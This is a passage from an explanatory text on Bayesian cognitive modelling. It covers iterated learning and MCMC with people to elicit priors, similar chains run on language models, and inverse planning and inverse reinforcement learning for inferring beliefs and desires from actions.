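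Of the 32 chains, 28 ended on a rising line. Eight of those had also started on one, so the more informative figure is 20 of the other 24. Earlier studies had found that people learn rising lines most easily, so this result fits the theory. But students who always chose their favourite relationship would also have ended on a rising line, so the result shows which relationship people favour but not how much probability they give to the alternatives. Three chains ended on a falling line, which may mean that people give it some weight, although two of the three had started on one.

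The 2009 experiment was a stricter test because the researchers could compare the chains with real distributions. Lewandowsky and colleagues asked 35 people in Australia and Louisiana about eight of the quantities from the 2006 study. Each person completed eight chains of 20 questions, with the chains mixed in random order. Each chain began at one of the five values of t from the earlier study, and the computer picked each new t uniformly at random between zero and the person's last answer. The researchers kept the last 10 answers of each chain.

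Each chain stayed within one person to test whether individuals know much about these quantities or only crowds do. In a chain, the rival two-memory rule eventually produces the same answer every time. Someone who remembers poems of 5 and 12 lines will eventually face a t of 5 or less and answer 5. The next t cannot be larger than 5, so every later answer will also be 5. After ten rounds, nearly everyone using this rule should therefore give constant answers, while a Bayesian's answers should still rise with t for most quantities.

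The table compares the two accounts for the six quantities the researchers analysed. "Error" is the typical gap between the distribution of people's answers and the distribution each account predicts, in the units of the quantity. The slope is how much a person's last ten answers rose for each unit of t.

| Quantity | Error, Bayesian | Error, two memories | Average slope | People with a slope of zero or less |
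|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film takings | 34.6 | 125.2 | 0.86 | 1 of 35 |
| Poem lengths | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.65 | 3 of 35 |
| Life spans | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.22 | 9 of 35 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 3.3 | 16.9 | 0.82 | 3 of 35 |
| Film running times | 10.7 | 18.6 | 0.13 | 16 of 35 |
| Cake baking times | 7.0 | 10.9 | 0.22 | 5 of 35 |

The two-memory rule fits slightly better for poems and life spans, but the slopes are strong evidence against it. Only one person in 35 gave flat or falling answers for films. Flat answers for life spans and running times are less informative, because a Bayesian with a Gaussian prior also gives nearly the same answer for every small t.

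Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that people might instead store many examples and retrieve a few new ones for each question. If they favour smaller totals in the right proportion, their answers will look exactly like draws from the posterior. The experiment rules out two fixed memories but not this account, so it leaves open whether people store anything like a probability distribution.

It also doesn't recover an individual's prior, because ten answers are too few to draw a distribution. The researchers therefore pooled all 35 people for that part of the analysis. They also compared the pooled answers with those that Bayesians holding the real distributions would have given to the same questions. The pooled answers matched the real distributions less closely than they matched these Bayesian answers. The spread was wrong for pharaohs and film takings, and the shape looked wrong for running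 times and cakes.

Still, the film answers are fair evidence that people were not reporting medians. If someone always multiplied t by 1.5, their answers would shrink by a quarter in an average round, because the next t is on average half the last answer. Starting from $60 million, ten more rounds would bring the average answer down to about $3.4 million. The actual answers did not fall anything like that much. Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that people seem to use the correct prior and to sample from the posterior, but add that neither can be observed on its own. A wrong prior combined with a different way of answering could produce the same chain.

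### Choosing between two options

People find some kinds of knowledge hard to put into numbers, such as what a typical giraffe looks like. Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, built a chain from choices instead. Markov chain Monte Carlo is the family of computing methods that Gibbs sampling belongs to. Many of its members work by proposing a small random change to the current value x and then accepting or rejecting it. One valid rule accepts the proposal x* with probability

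P(accept x*) = p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x))

Once the chain's values follow p, this rule makes it move from x to x* as often as it moves back, so p is the distribution it settles on. Psychologists had long used the same formula to describe how people choose between two options. Sanborn and Griffiths saw that a person could perform the acceptance step. The experimenter shows the person the current object and the proposed one, asks which belongs to the category, and keeps the one the person picks.

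The film question could take this form too. A student with γ = 1.71 thinks a total of $60 million is twice as likely as one of $90 million, so the student should pick $90 million a third of the time. The question would include no partial amount t, so it would not matter how people think t arises. But people may pick the more probable total more often than this. If they raise each probability to a power β before comparing, the chain settles on a distribution proportional to p(x)^β. This way of choosing is the softmax rule, with the logarithm of the probability as the value. A student with β = 2 would pick $90 million a fifth of the time, and we would infer γ = 3.42 from the chain. The peak of the distribution stays in the right place, but its width depends on β.

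Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method by teaching people a distribution and trying to recover it from their choices. Subjects learned to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by height. The farmed fish's heights had a Gaussian distribution, with one of two means and one of two standard deviations, while the ocean fish could be any size within a range. The subjects then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm, in three chains with different starting heights. For the 40 subjects whose data the researchers used, the recovered means matched the true ones well. The recovered spreads were larger for people who had seen more varied farmed fish, but they tended to be too wide, either because people misjudged heights or because β was below 1.

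This is a better test than the one with everyday quantities because the researchers controlled what people had learned. But they dropped eight subjects whose chains never crossed one another, so the good match describes only the people for whom the method worked. They also used the method on stick figures with nine adjustable dimensions. One subject's chains for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs moved to different regions, and the average figure for each looked like the right animal.

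*Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) points out that each choice between two options reveals little and that small proposed changes make the chain explore slowly. It proposes a more general version of the method. Researchers still use chains of this type with people. For example, *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) uses them to study people's expectations about how networks are connected.

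### Checking that a chain has settled

Researchers usually check for convergence by starting several chains far apart and seeing whether they end up in the same place. Sanborn and Griffiths required every chain to cross another one, which took most subjects about 20 choices, and discarded the answers before that. They call crossing necessary for convergence but not sufficient. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the answers from their five starting values at each round and found no significant difference after one to four rounds, depending on the quantity. With about seven people per starting value and a strict threshold, the test could easily have missed a difference, so discarding ten rounds was sensible. They also mixed the chains together to guard against fatigue. Tired people might drift towards some easy answer, but they are unlikely to drift towards a different one for each quantity.

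A chain can pass all these checks and still give the wrong prior. The walker who always picks the most probable answer says "for the day" from either starting point, so those chains agree at once. Chains also converge for a student who always reports the median. If this student has the historical prior for pharaohs' reigns, the answer is always t plus 6.5 years, and the starting point soon has little effect. The chain's answers then have a mean of about 13 years and a standard deviation of about 4.6, while the student's prior has a mean of about 19 and a standard deviation of about 13.

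Agreement between chains therefore shows that the starting point no longer matters, but it doesn't show that the result is a prior. To test that, researchers can teach participants a known distribution and check whether the chains recover it, as in the fish experiment, or use the recovered prior to predict answers to a different kind of question.

### Chains of answers from language models

A language model can answer thousands of chained questions cheaply. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each of several quantities on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They set its temperature to 1, which samples each word with the probability the model gives it. The questions covered the six everyday quantities in the table above, the bias of a coin, and how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off.

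For the everyday quantities, GPT-4's distributions peaked in the same places as the human distributions from 2009. Zhu and Griffiths judged this by eye because they had the human results only as published charts. The full distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for pharaohs, where GPT-4's answers were more accurate than people's. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the film chains took 11 of the 12 rounds to converge and the poem chains took 10, leaving only one or two rounds after convergence.

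For a stronger check using the questions about genes, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for new causal judgements and compared them with Bayesian models that used different priors. The prior from the chains did slightly better overall than a flat prior, which treats every strength as equally likely. For proteins that turn genes on, the correlation was 0.86 with the prior from the chains and 0.85 with the flat prior. For proteins that turn genes off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error, 0.26 against 0.27.

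Zhu and Griffiths then used chains for questions with no known answer, and got median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These dates are much weaker evidence of what the model expects, because the chains assumed, for instance, that human-level AI was equally likely to arrive in any year between 2024 and the predicted date of superhuman AI, and no second set of questions checked the result. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) reports that adaptive chains recover a model's representations more efficiently than asking for them directly.

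The coin result is the most doubtful. In each round GPT-4 was given the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and the chains drifted towards coins that always land heads or always land tails. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer an explanation that involves no prior. Suppose the model just copies the proportion, answering 70 after 7 heads in 10. The number of heads in the next ten flips may differ from 7 by chance, the model will copy the new proportion, and the chain will wander until it reaches 0 or 10 heads, where it stays. A chain that starts from 7 heads would end at all heads 70% of the time. People's chains drift to the same extremes, so the human result needs the same scrutiny.

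Cui and Yu tested this on six other models by varying the starting value. GPT-4o-mini behaved like the copier: its final results depended on where the chain began. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave distributions centred on a fair coin from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards tails. GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could get stuck only there. On life spans, all six models reached similar distributions from every start.

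Cui and Yu interpret that agreement as a sign that the models were sampling their answers from a posterior. They argue convincingly that their test can detect a model that copies, but it can't confirm sampling, because a model that always reported its median life span would also reach the same distribution from every start.

Later work gives more reason to doubt sampling. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for random whole numbers from 0 to 99 and for draws from a standard Gaussian. Numbers requested one at a time were badly skewed, and the version trained to follow instructions had its own biases. Choi and colleagues also explain that a chain can settle even when a model's answers fit no single joint distribution, by reaching a compromise between inconsistent answers. They find such compromises useful for getting consistent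 answers out of a model, but a settled chain therefore doesn't prove that the model has a prior.

Models have become much better at applying Bayes' rule. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models an explicit prior over invented classes of protein and asked them to update it as experimental results came in. Language models generally violated Bayes' rule, but modern reasoning models computed exact posteriors and, when they could run code, closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. Chaining judgements still won't sample a model's prior if the model computes the posterior correctly but then reports its best estimate, like the student who always gives the median.

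With a language model there is a way to avoid the sampling assumption, because researchers can often read the probability of every possible answer. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, use those probabilities in place of a chain. Their model is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with a noise term:

log odds of an answer = log prior odds + weight of the evidence in the prompt + noise

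Cheng and colleagues fit one set of prior odds to many prompts at once. To test the method, they gave small Gemma and Llama models strings of random letters and asked how far each string had been shifted along the alphabet. Random letters give no evidence for any of the 26 possible shifts, so the evidence term is zero and any steady preference must come from the model. Each model had clear preferences, which differed between models. Cheng and colleagues do not assume that the models use Bayes' rule, and they treat the recovered prior as a summary of behaviour rather than something stored inside the model. For prompts that do contain evidence, the researcher has to supply its weight, so the result depends on an assumed likelihood.

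## Inferring beliefs and desires from actions with a POMDP

Single predictions and iterated learning both need someone who is willing to answer questions. Often an observer has only a record of what a person did, and people's actions depend on what they want as well as on what they believe. A POMDP represents both, so an observer can infer them together by running it backwards:

1. List the states the world might be in.
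2. List candidate initial beliefs, each of which gives a probability to every state, and candidate rewards.
3. For each combination of belief and reward, solve the POMDP. This means working out how much each action is worth to a person with those rewards, at every belief they might come to hold along the way.
4. Follow the person's path. At each step, update the candidate belief with whatever the person could see, and use the softmax choice rule to calculate how probable their next action was.
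5. Multiply these probabilities together, multiply the result by the observer's own prior for that combination, and rescale.

Psychologists call this approach Bayesian theory of mind, where "theory of mind" means the ability to explain what people do by what they believe and want. It grew out of a simpler method that inferred people's goals by inverting a model of planning, as in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). These models used MDPs, so they could not represent a false belief.

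### A student looks for lunch

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a student who leaves his office to buy lunch. He can see a Korean food truck in the near parking space, but a building hides the far space, which might hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected the Mexican truck to be in the far space, although it never appears.

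Some made-up numbers show where this conclusion comes from. Let each step cost 1. The Korean truck is worth 5 to the student and is 2 steps away, so going straight there is worth 3. His favourite truck is worth 10 and may be in the far space, 4 steps away. If it isn't there, he has to walk 4 steps back to the Korean truck and ends up with 5 − 8 = −3. If p is the probability he gives to finding his favourite, then

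value of looking = p(10 − 4) + (1 − p)(5 − 8) = 9p − 3

This is more than 3 only if p is above 2/3, so a student who walks on is probably fairly sure that his favourite is there. But if the favourite is worth 20, looking is worth 19p − 3 and p only has to be above about 0.32, so the same walk could come from a strong desire instead of a strong belief.

The full procedure assigns a probability to each explanation. Suppose the observer considers three beliefs and two rewards, starts with all six combinations equally likely, and sets β to 1.

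| Student's p | Worth of favourite | Value of looking | Chance of walking on | Observer's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | −1.2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 18% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4.2 | 77% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.8 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.5 | 97% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 12.2 | Over 99% | 33% |

The walk nearly rules out the possibility that the student thinks his favourite is unlikely to be there, but leaves three explanations with similar probabilities. It also makes the observer's estimate of the student's belief depend on how much he values his favourite. If a friend of the student tells the observer that the favourite is worth only 10 to him, the probability that he was 80% sure rises from 58% to 80%. If the friend says 20, it falls to 48%.

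A longer detour is evidence of a firmer belief, a stronger desire or both. If the far space were 6 steps away and the walk back took 6 more, the student would need a p above 0.91 for a favourite worth 10, and above 0.48 for one worth 20.

When the student turns back, the observer learns which truck he wanted. Before the turn, he might have been walking towards either of the hidden trucks. When he sees the Lebanese truck, he can eat there or go back to the Korean one, which is now worth 5 − 4 = 1. He goes back, so the Lebanese truck is probably worth less than 1 to him and wasn't the reason for the walk.

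Suppose the observer considers four kinds of student. Each kind values one of the two hidden trucks at 10 and places no value on the other. Each is 80% sure that a particular truck is in the far space, whether or not he wants it, and gives the other truck a 10% chance of being there. When the student walks on, the observer assigns a probability of just under 50% to each of the two kinds who expect their favourite truck. When the student turns back, the observer assigns 99% to the kind who wanted the Mexican truck and expected to find it.

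The turn does not show how much he wanted Mexican food or how sure he was of finding it. By then he can see that the Mexican truck isn't there, so his choice depends only on the Korean and Lebanese trucks. If an observer couldn't already tell whether he had been 50% sure and very keen or 80% sure and moderately keen, seeing him turn doesn't help them decide.

Context can help by changing the observer's prior. In 2011, Baker and colleagues gave the example of Harold, who crosses campus and finds the library locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been nearly certain it was closed but so desperate for a book that he took the chance. The second explanation is more plausible at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and want to use the returns drop box.

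### The formula for a single step

For one look and one action, Baker and colleagues write the inference as a product of four terms. In the notation used for POMDPs above, b₀ is the person's belief before looking, o is what they see, b₁ is their belief afterwards, R is their reward function, s is the situation and a is the action:

P(b₀, b₁, R, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, R) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, R, s)

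The terms run backwards from the action to its causes.

- P(a | b₁, R) is the planning term. It is the probability that someone with this updated belief and these rewards would take the action, according to the softmax rule. At the corner of the building, it makes turning back very unlikely for a student who loves Lebanese food.
- P(b₁ | o, b₀) is the belief update. The model assumes that people follow Bayes' rule, so a student who sees the Lebanese truck stops expecting the Mexican one.
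- P(o | s) is the perception term, which gives the probability of seeing something in a given situation. The model calculates everything in the student's line of sight from where he stands, and assumes that he takes it in.
- P(b₀, R, s) is the observer's prior over the person's initial beliefs, the person's desires and the state of the world. Baker and colleagues spread it roughly evenly over a grid of possibilities.

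For a longer path, the model repeats the calculation at each step and can use the student's final actions to revise its estimate of his initial beliefs.

Because the situation s is one of the unknowns, an observer can also use the formula to learn about the world. If the student goes behind the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there that he likes better than the Korean one, even if the observer can't see it.

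An error in one term distorts the inferences about the others. If the student was looking at his phone and missed a Lebanese truck he would have liked, a model that assumes he sees everything in view would infer that he dislikes Lebanese food. The 2011 version allowed for this by including a small probability that the student fails to notice something in view. Both versions assume that he knows how his own movements work, so explaining the actions of someone with false beliefs about that requires a different model.

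### Comparing the model with human observers

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed short animations of the lunch problem to 17 volunteers from a university pool, and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The student appeared as a triangle moving around a grid. The researchers varied which trucks were present, the shape of the building, the starting point and the path, and analysed 73 scenarios. People rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought, before setting off, was in the far space.

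The second experiment, with 176 people recruited online, reversed the problem. A student was looking for one of three food carts, and people knew that he liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian. The Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. People saw his path but not the carts, and rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements was in 19 scenarios. In one, the student looked into the north hall, walked to the west hall and then returned to eat in the north. People judged that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. This makes sense if the Afghani cart was closed. If the north cart had been the Colombian one, he would have checked the east before settling for it.

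The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the student knew where every truck was, and another that he did not mind how far he walked. The third left out mental states and used only cues such as movement towards or away from a truck. The table gives each model's correlations with people's average ratings on scenarios the researchers had not used to fit the models.

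| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, but the first experiment is weaker evidence for it than the correlations suggest. People's ratings of desire depended almost entirely on which of seven types of scenario they saw, such as "checks the far space and returns". Within a type, the model's predictions had no detectable relation to people's ratings. The correlation of 0.91 therefore mostly reflects success on seven types of scenario rather than on 73 individual scenarios. For beliefs, the model based on movement cues did about as well as the full model. It had ten weights fitted to the ratings, and its predictions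 mostly fell into two clusters, so it missed the finer differences between scenarios. Even so, the first experiment gives little reason to prefer the full model as an account of how people judge beliefs.

The second experiment better distinguishes the full model from the movement cues. The cues had 48 fitted weights but still did much worse, on a task that didn't involve asking people directly about beliefs or desires.

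Baker and colleagues reported similar results in 2011, with correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. A version of the model in which the student never updated his beliefs reached only 0.61 and 0.39. The 2011 results are probably not an independent confirmation, because that paper also describes 78 scenarios and 17 volunteers, with the same numbers of men and women and one man excluded for the same reason. The earlier analysis left out the trials that stopped halfway along the path because many people had found them confusing.

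These experiments test whether the model reproduces what observers attribute to an actor, not whether the actor really has those beliefs. The actor was a triangle following a path that the experimenters had chosen, so it had no beliefs. The model could match observers perfectly and still be unreliable about the people they observe. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility. They think people may plan quite efficiently when walking towards food, but suggest that observers also assume rationality in settings where people don't plan well. In those settings the model would make the same mistakes as the observers.

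### Inferring rewards when the beliefs are known

Machine-learning researchers came to the same problem through inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) calls the two approaches equivalent, since both infer rewards from actions that are assumed to be optimal given the actor's beliefs. In practice, they have often differed in what is treated as unknown.

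*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends IRL from MDPs to POMDPs. The observer knows how the world works, what the demonstrator saw and did, and what the demonstrator believed at the start. The observer can therefore use Bayes' rule to calculate the demonstrator's beliefs at every step, and only has to infer the reward.

One of their test problems shows why the agent's beliefs matter. An agent must choose between two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. It can listen for the tiger for a penalty of 1, and what it hears is correct 85% of the time. It starts out thinking the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so hearing it on the left once makes the agent 85% sure it is there, and hearing it there twice makes the agent 97% sure. The expected reward for opening the right-hand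 door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 after one sound and about 6.7 after two. The best policy is therefore to wait for the second sound, and an observer who sees the agent wait can infer that it strongly wants to avoid the tiger.

Now suppose the agent had a reliable tip and started at 85%. It would open the door after one sound, when it was 97% sure. An observer who assumed it had started at 50% would think it had opened the door when only 85% sure, and would conclude that it wasn't very worried about the tiger.

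Choi and Kim's main method for learning from recorded behaviour works as follows:

1. Rebuild the demonstrator's beliefs from its actions and observations.
2. Guess a reward function, usually a weighted sum of features such as "is in the goal square".
3. Solve the POMDP to find the best policy for that reward.
4. Choose new weights that make the demonstrator's behaviour score higher than every policy found so far, by as large a margin as possible.
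5. Repeat until the best policy does about as well as the demonstrator.

They tried three variants on five problems with simulated demonstrators that behaved optimally. On four of the problems, the two better variants found rewards whose best policy was as good as the demonstrator's. On the fifth, a 129-state problem about a rover that samples rocks, the demonstrator scored 21.1. The same two variants scored about 20 with 11 well-chosen features, but only 18 to 19 with 1,024 less informative ones.

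The scores measure how good the resulting behaviour is under the true reward, not how close the inferred reward is to the true one. Choi and Kim explain this choice with the tiger problem. If the prize is worth 5.68 instead of 10, the best policy stays the same. If the prize is still worth 10 but listening has a reward of 3.05, the policy changes, even though this second set of rewards is closer to the true one. A high score shows that the inferred reward can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, but other rewards may do so equally well.

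Exact knowledge of how the world works is a strong assumption outside a simulation. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) relaxes it by learning a model of the world. The method uses this model to reconstruct beliefs, and infers a reward from comparisons between pairs of action records. Errors in the model cause errors in the beliefs, which in turn cause errors in the reward. The paper gives an upper limit on the error in the reward.

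### People who are both mistaken and tempted

False beliefs are only one reason people fail to get what they want. Evans and colleagues, whose vegetarian cafe example appeared in the first section, also modelled people who give in to temptation. Their model infers a person's rewards, beliefs and tendency to change plans together.

The tendency comes from hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd. A larger k means more impatience. Unlike the fixed discount factor δ of an ordinary MDP, hyperbolic discounting can reverse a person's preferences as time passes. Suppose k = 1, a cafe worth 6 is six steps away, and a doughnut shop worth 4 is four steps away on the same road. At the start, the cafe counts for 6/7, or 0.86, and the doughnut shop for 4/5, or 0.80, so the person sets out for the cafe. Three steps later, the cafe counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the doughnut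 shop for 4/2 = 2, so they stop for a doughnut.

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner. A naive planner doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, so it takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the doughnut shop, and stops there instead. A sophisticated planner foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Each candidate explanation therefore has five parts: the rewards, the initial beliefs, the type of planner, k and β. They put a uniform prior on each part and calculate the joint posterior.

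In the model, belief and desire are linked for the roundabout route past the closed Noodle Shop, much as they are in the lunch example. If the person was confident that the shop was open, the route makes most sense if they liked noodles a lot. If they thought it was closed, the route gives no information about how much they like noodles, because they would have taken it either way. An observer can learn what someone thinks of an option only if that person believes it is available.

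The researchers then compared the model with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the character had accurate beliefs and had seen him choose the vegetarian cafe before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which he gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, described in the first section, people favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation as explanations of the roundabout route. Another 31 people, who saw a character head towards the cafe but end up at the doughnut shop, also favoured those explanations over temptation. The model ranked the explanations in a broadly similar way. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it predicts these routes only for a narrow range of rewards.

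In the third experiment, 50 people saw a character choose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. He took the long route when he chose the cafe. The model gave a 59% probability that he preferred the cafe, and 54% of people agreed. With 50 people, 54% is indistinguishable from an even split. But it does show that about half of them didn't simply infer his preference from what he chose most often, which is what a model without temptation does.

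This work also uses human judgement as the standard, so the doubt about the triangle applies equally to it. Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard is a priority for further work.

### The cost of solving a POMDP for every hypothesis

All these methods have to solve a decision problem repeatedly, because to score an action under a hypothesis, the observer must know what a person who fits that hypothesis would do. In Choi and Kim's experiments, solving POMDPs took 79% of the computing time on average when the method learned from recorded behaviour. The slowest runs, on the 129-state rover problem, took more than eight hours.

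Even an ordinary MDP can take a lot of computation to solve. Rawat and Rust explain that each round of the simplest solution method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. If the state has d continuous dimensions, a grid with N points along each has N^d states, and in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth.

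A POMDP has continuous dimensions even when the world is discrete, because the probability assigned to each possible state can take any value between 0 and 1. The far parking space has three possible contents, and a grid that changes probabilities in steps of one sixth has 28 possible beliefs about them. The experiment with the food carts had 24 possible worlds, for which a grid with the same steps would have 475,020 beliefs. Baker and colleagues used a grid for the first problem and an approximate method that calculates values at selected beliefs for the second.

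A solved POMDP gives the value of acting from any belief, so any observer can reduce computation by reusing one solution for every candidate initial belief. The 2011 model had seven reward levels for each of three trucks, which makes 343 reward functions. It needed one solution for each function, however many initial beliefs it considered.

Better solvers and more structure have made it possible to solve larger problems. In *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) handle tens of thousands of states by solving a series of linear approximations, and use extra information about the task to reduce the number of demonstrations they need. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* stores a separate belief about the location of each object. If three objects could each be in ten places, a joint belief would need a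 probability for each of 1,000 arrangements, while separate beliefs need only 30 probabilities. However, separate beliefs can't represent a belief such as "the keys are wherever the wallet is".

Some methods avoid solving the POMDP. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does so for problems in which an agent gathers evidence until it decides to stop, which roughly describes the tiger problem. Its method works without information about how reliable the agent's evidence is. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the agent plans from a single state that it believes to be true, which reduces planning to an ordinary search for a route. This loses some of what made the lunch example informative, because a student who plans as if the Mexican truck were certainly there will walk on whenever 10 − 4 is more than 3,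 whether he is 70% or 95% sure.

Language models can replace other parts of the calculation. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), a system from 2024 called BIP-ALM keeps the Bayesian structure but has a language model estimate the likelihoods. *AutoToM* (2025) automates an earlier step, in which a researcher would normally decide which beliefs, goals and observations the model should contain. It proposes a model for the situation, performs the Bayesian inference and adjusts the model as necessary. These systems can work from videos and stories without a hand-written POMDP, but their conclusions depend on whether the language model's estimates of how likely an action is are right for the person in question.

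Researchers can reduce computation further by training a neural network to infer beliefs directly from behaviour. This is called amortised inference, because most of the computation happens once, during training, and each new case then needs little. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2017 that neural networks might speed up their model in this way. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach because calculating the exact posterior over several interacting beliefs is intractable. Its network estimates a person's beliefs from what they saw and did.

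*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on simulated pedestrians who visit 24 places. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and believes each place to be either open or closed, so there are about 16.8 million possible sets of beliefs, too many to try one by one. The network's input is ten of a pedestrian's earlier routes, five recent ones and the current route so far. If the pedestrian used to visit a place but has lately stayed away, the network can treat this as evidence that they think it is closed. It then uses the inferred beliefs and desires, together with the current route, to predict where the pedestrian is going. When the researchers changed an inferred belief from "open" to "closed", the predicted chance of a visit went down, as it should, although the researchers describe the effect as complex.

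These pedestrians are simpler than the student because their beliefs don't change during a walk. The network also learned from the simulator's record of what each pedestrian believed and wanted. Doering and colleagues say they can check its answers only because they have this record, and they don't claim that behaviour alone would reveal the beliefs. Data on real people lack this record, so a network that seems to have inferred a belief may have learned only a pattern that correlates with it.

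## Testing belief recovery on real and simulated demonstrators

Some demonstrators, unlike an animated triangle, have beliefs that a method could get right or wrong. A simulated agent's beliefs are easy to check because its programmer set them, but the agent also behaves exactly as the method assumes. People often don't, and their beliefs are harder to check.

Any method also has to take some parts of the decision process as given to infer the rest. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) calls the fixed parts normative and the inferred parts descriptive, and points out that a researcher can't infer anything useful without fixing something. Most work on IRL fixes the demonstrator's beliefs and infers the reward. Researchers who want to infer the beliefs usually fix the reward instead, by choosing a task where it is obvious.

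### People who act well on a false model

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) argue in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that someone who performs badly may be doing the right thing given how they think the world works. A driver who skids on ice, for example, may have braked at the right time for a dry road. Their method assumes that the researcher knows how the world really works and knows the demonstrator's reward on a set of training tasks. It recovers the demonstrator's internal model of how the world works, which they assume stays the same across tasks.

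The researcher wants to know what the person expected each action to do, and the only evidence of that is which actions the person chose. Researchers usually learn how actions change the world by recording what followed each action, but that doesn't work here because the record doesn't include the person's expectations.

The walker's trouble with doors shows how a choice can reveal an expectation. Suppose each door opens by either pushing or pulling, but not both, and the walker gets one try. Getting in has a reward of 4, and β is 1. A walker who gives probability q to "pull" values pulling at 4q and pushing at 4(1 − q), so under the softmax rule the odds of pulling are exp(8q − 4). If the walker pulls at nine doors out of ten, q must be about 0.77. If the reward were 8, the same behaviour would imply a q of only 0.64, so the observer needs to know the reward to infer q.

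Reddy and colleagues call their method for longer sequences of actions inverse soft Q-learning. It assumes that the demonstrator uses the softmax rule with β = 1, and that the Q-values satisfy two equations, where T̂ is the internal model:

Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + δ V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The equation for Q is called the soft Bellman equation. It has the same form as the Q formula for an ordinary MDP but uses the demonstrator's T̂ in place of the true T. The equation for V makes it a smoothed version of the best action's value, slightly higher when several actions are good. The method then works as follows:

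1. Record the demonstrator on several tasks with known rewards.
2. Start with a guess at Q for each task, and a single guess at T̂ for all of them.
3. Adjust the Q-values to make the recorded actions more probable.
4. At the same time, adjust the Q-values and T̂ to bring the two sides of the soft Bellman equation closer together for every state and action.
5. Continue until there is no further improvement.

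Step 3 alone would allow any Q-values that fitted the actions. Step 4 requires them to be the values a person would arrive at if they believed T̂. In practice, the method minimises a single loss that combines the improbability of the actions with a penalty for the squared gap between the two sides of the equation. When there are too many states to check, the method checks a sample from random play.

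### Why one task is not enough

For example, a player in a corridor of five squares has two buttons, A and B, and believes that A moves them one square to the right and B one square to the left. The goal is at the right-hand end, so the player always presses A. Someone who thought that A led straight to the goal from any square would do the same, and that belief fits the presses at least as well because it makes A even more attractive.

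In the extreme case Reddy and colleagues describe, the model has every action lead straight to the goal. Under the softmax rule, a player who believed this would have no reason to prefer A to B, so the best-fitting model would have only the buttons the player pressed lead straight to the goal. From either model, we learn about the task's reward but nothing about the player's beliefs.

Moving the goal to the left-hand end doesn't solve the problem, because the player might think that B leads straight there. But the jumping model fails when the goal is in the middle. Under that model, neither button would ever reach the goal, so the player should press at random, and the probability that ten presses in a row all fit the one-square model would be about 1 in 1,000. Some wrong models would still fit the presses, such as one in which A jumps from the first square to the third. Testing more goals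 helps to rule those out.

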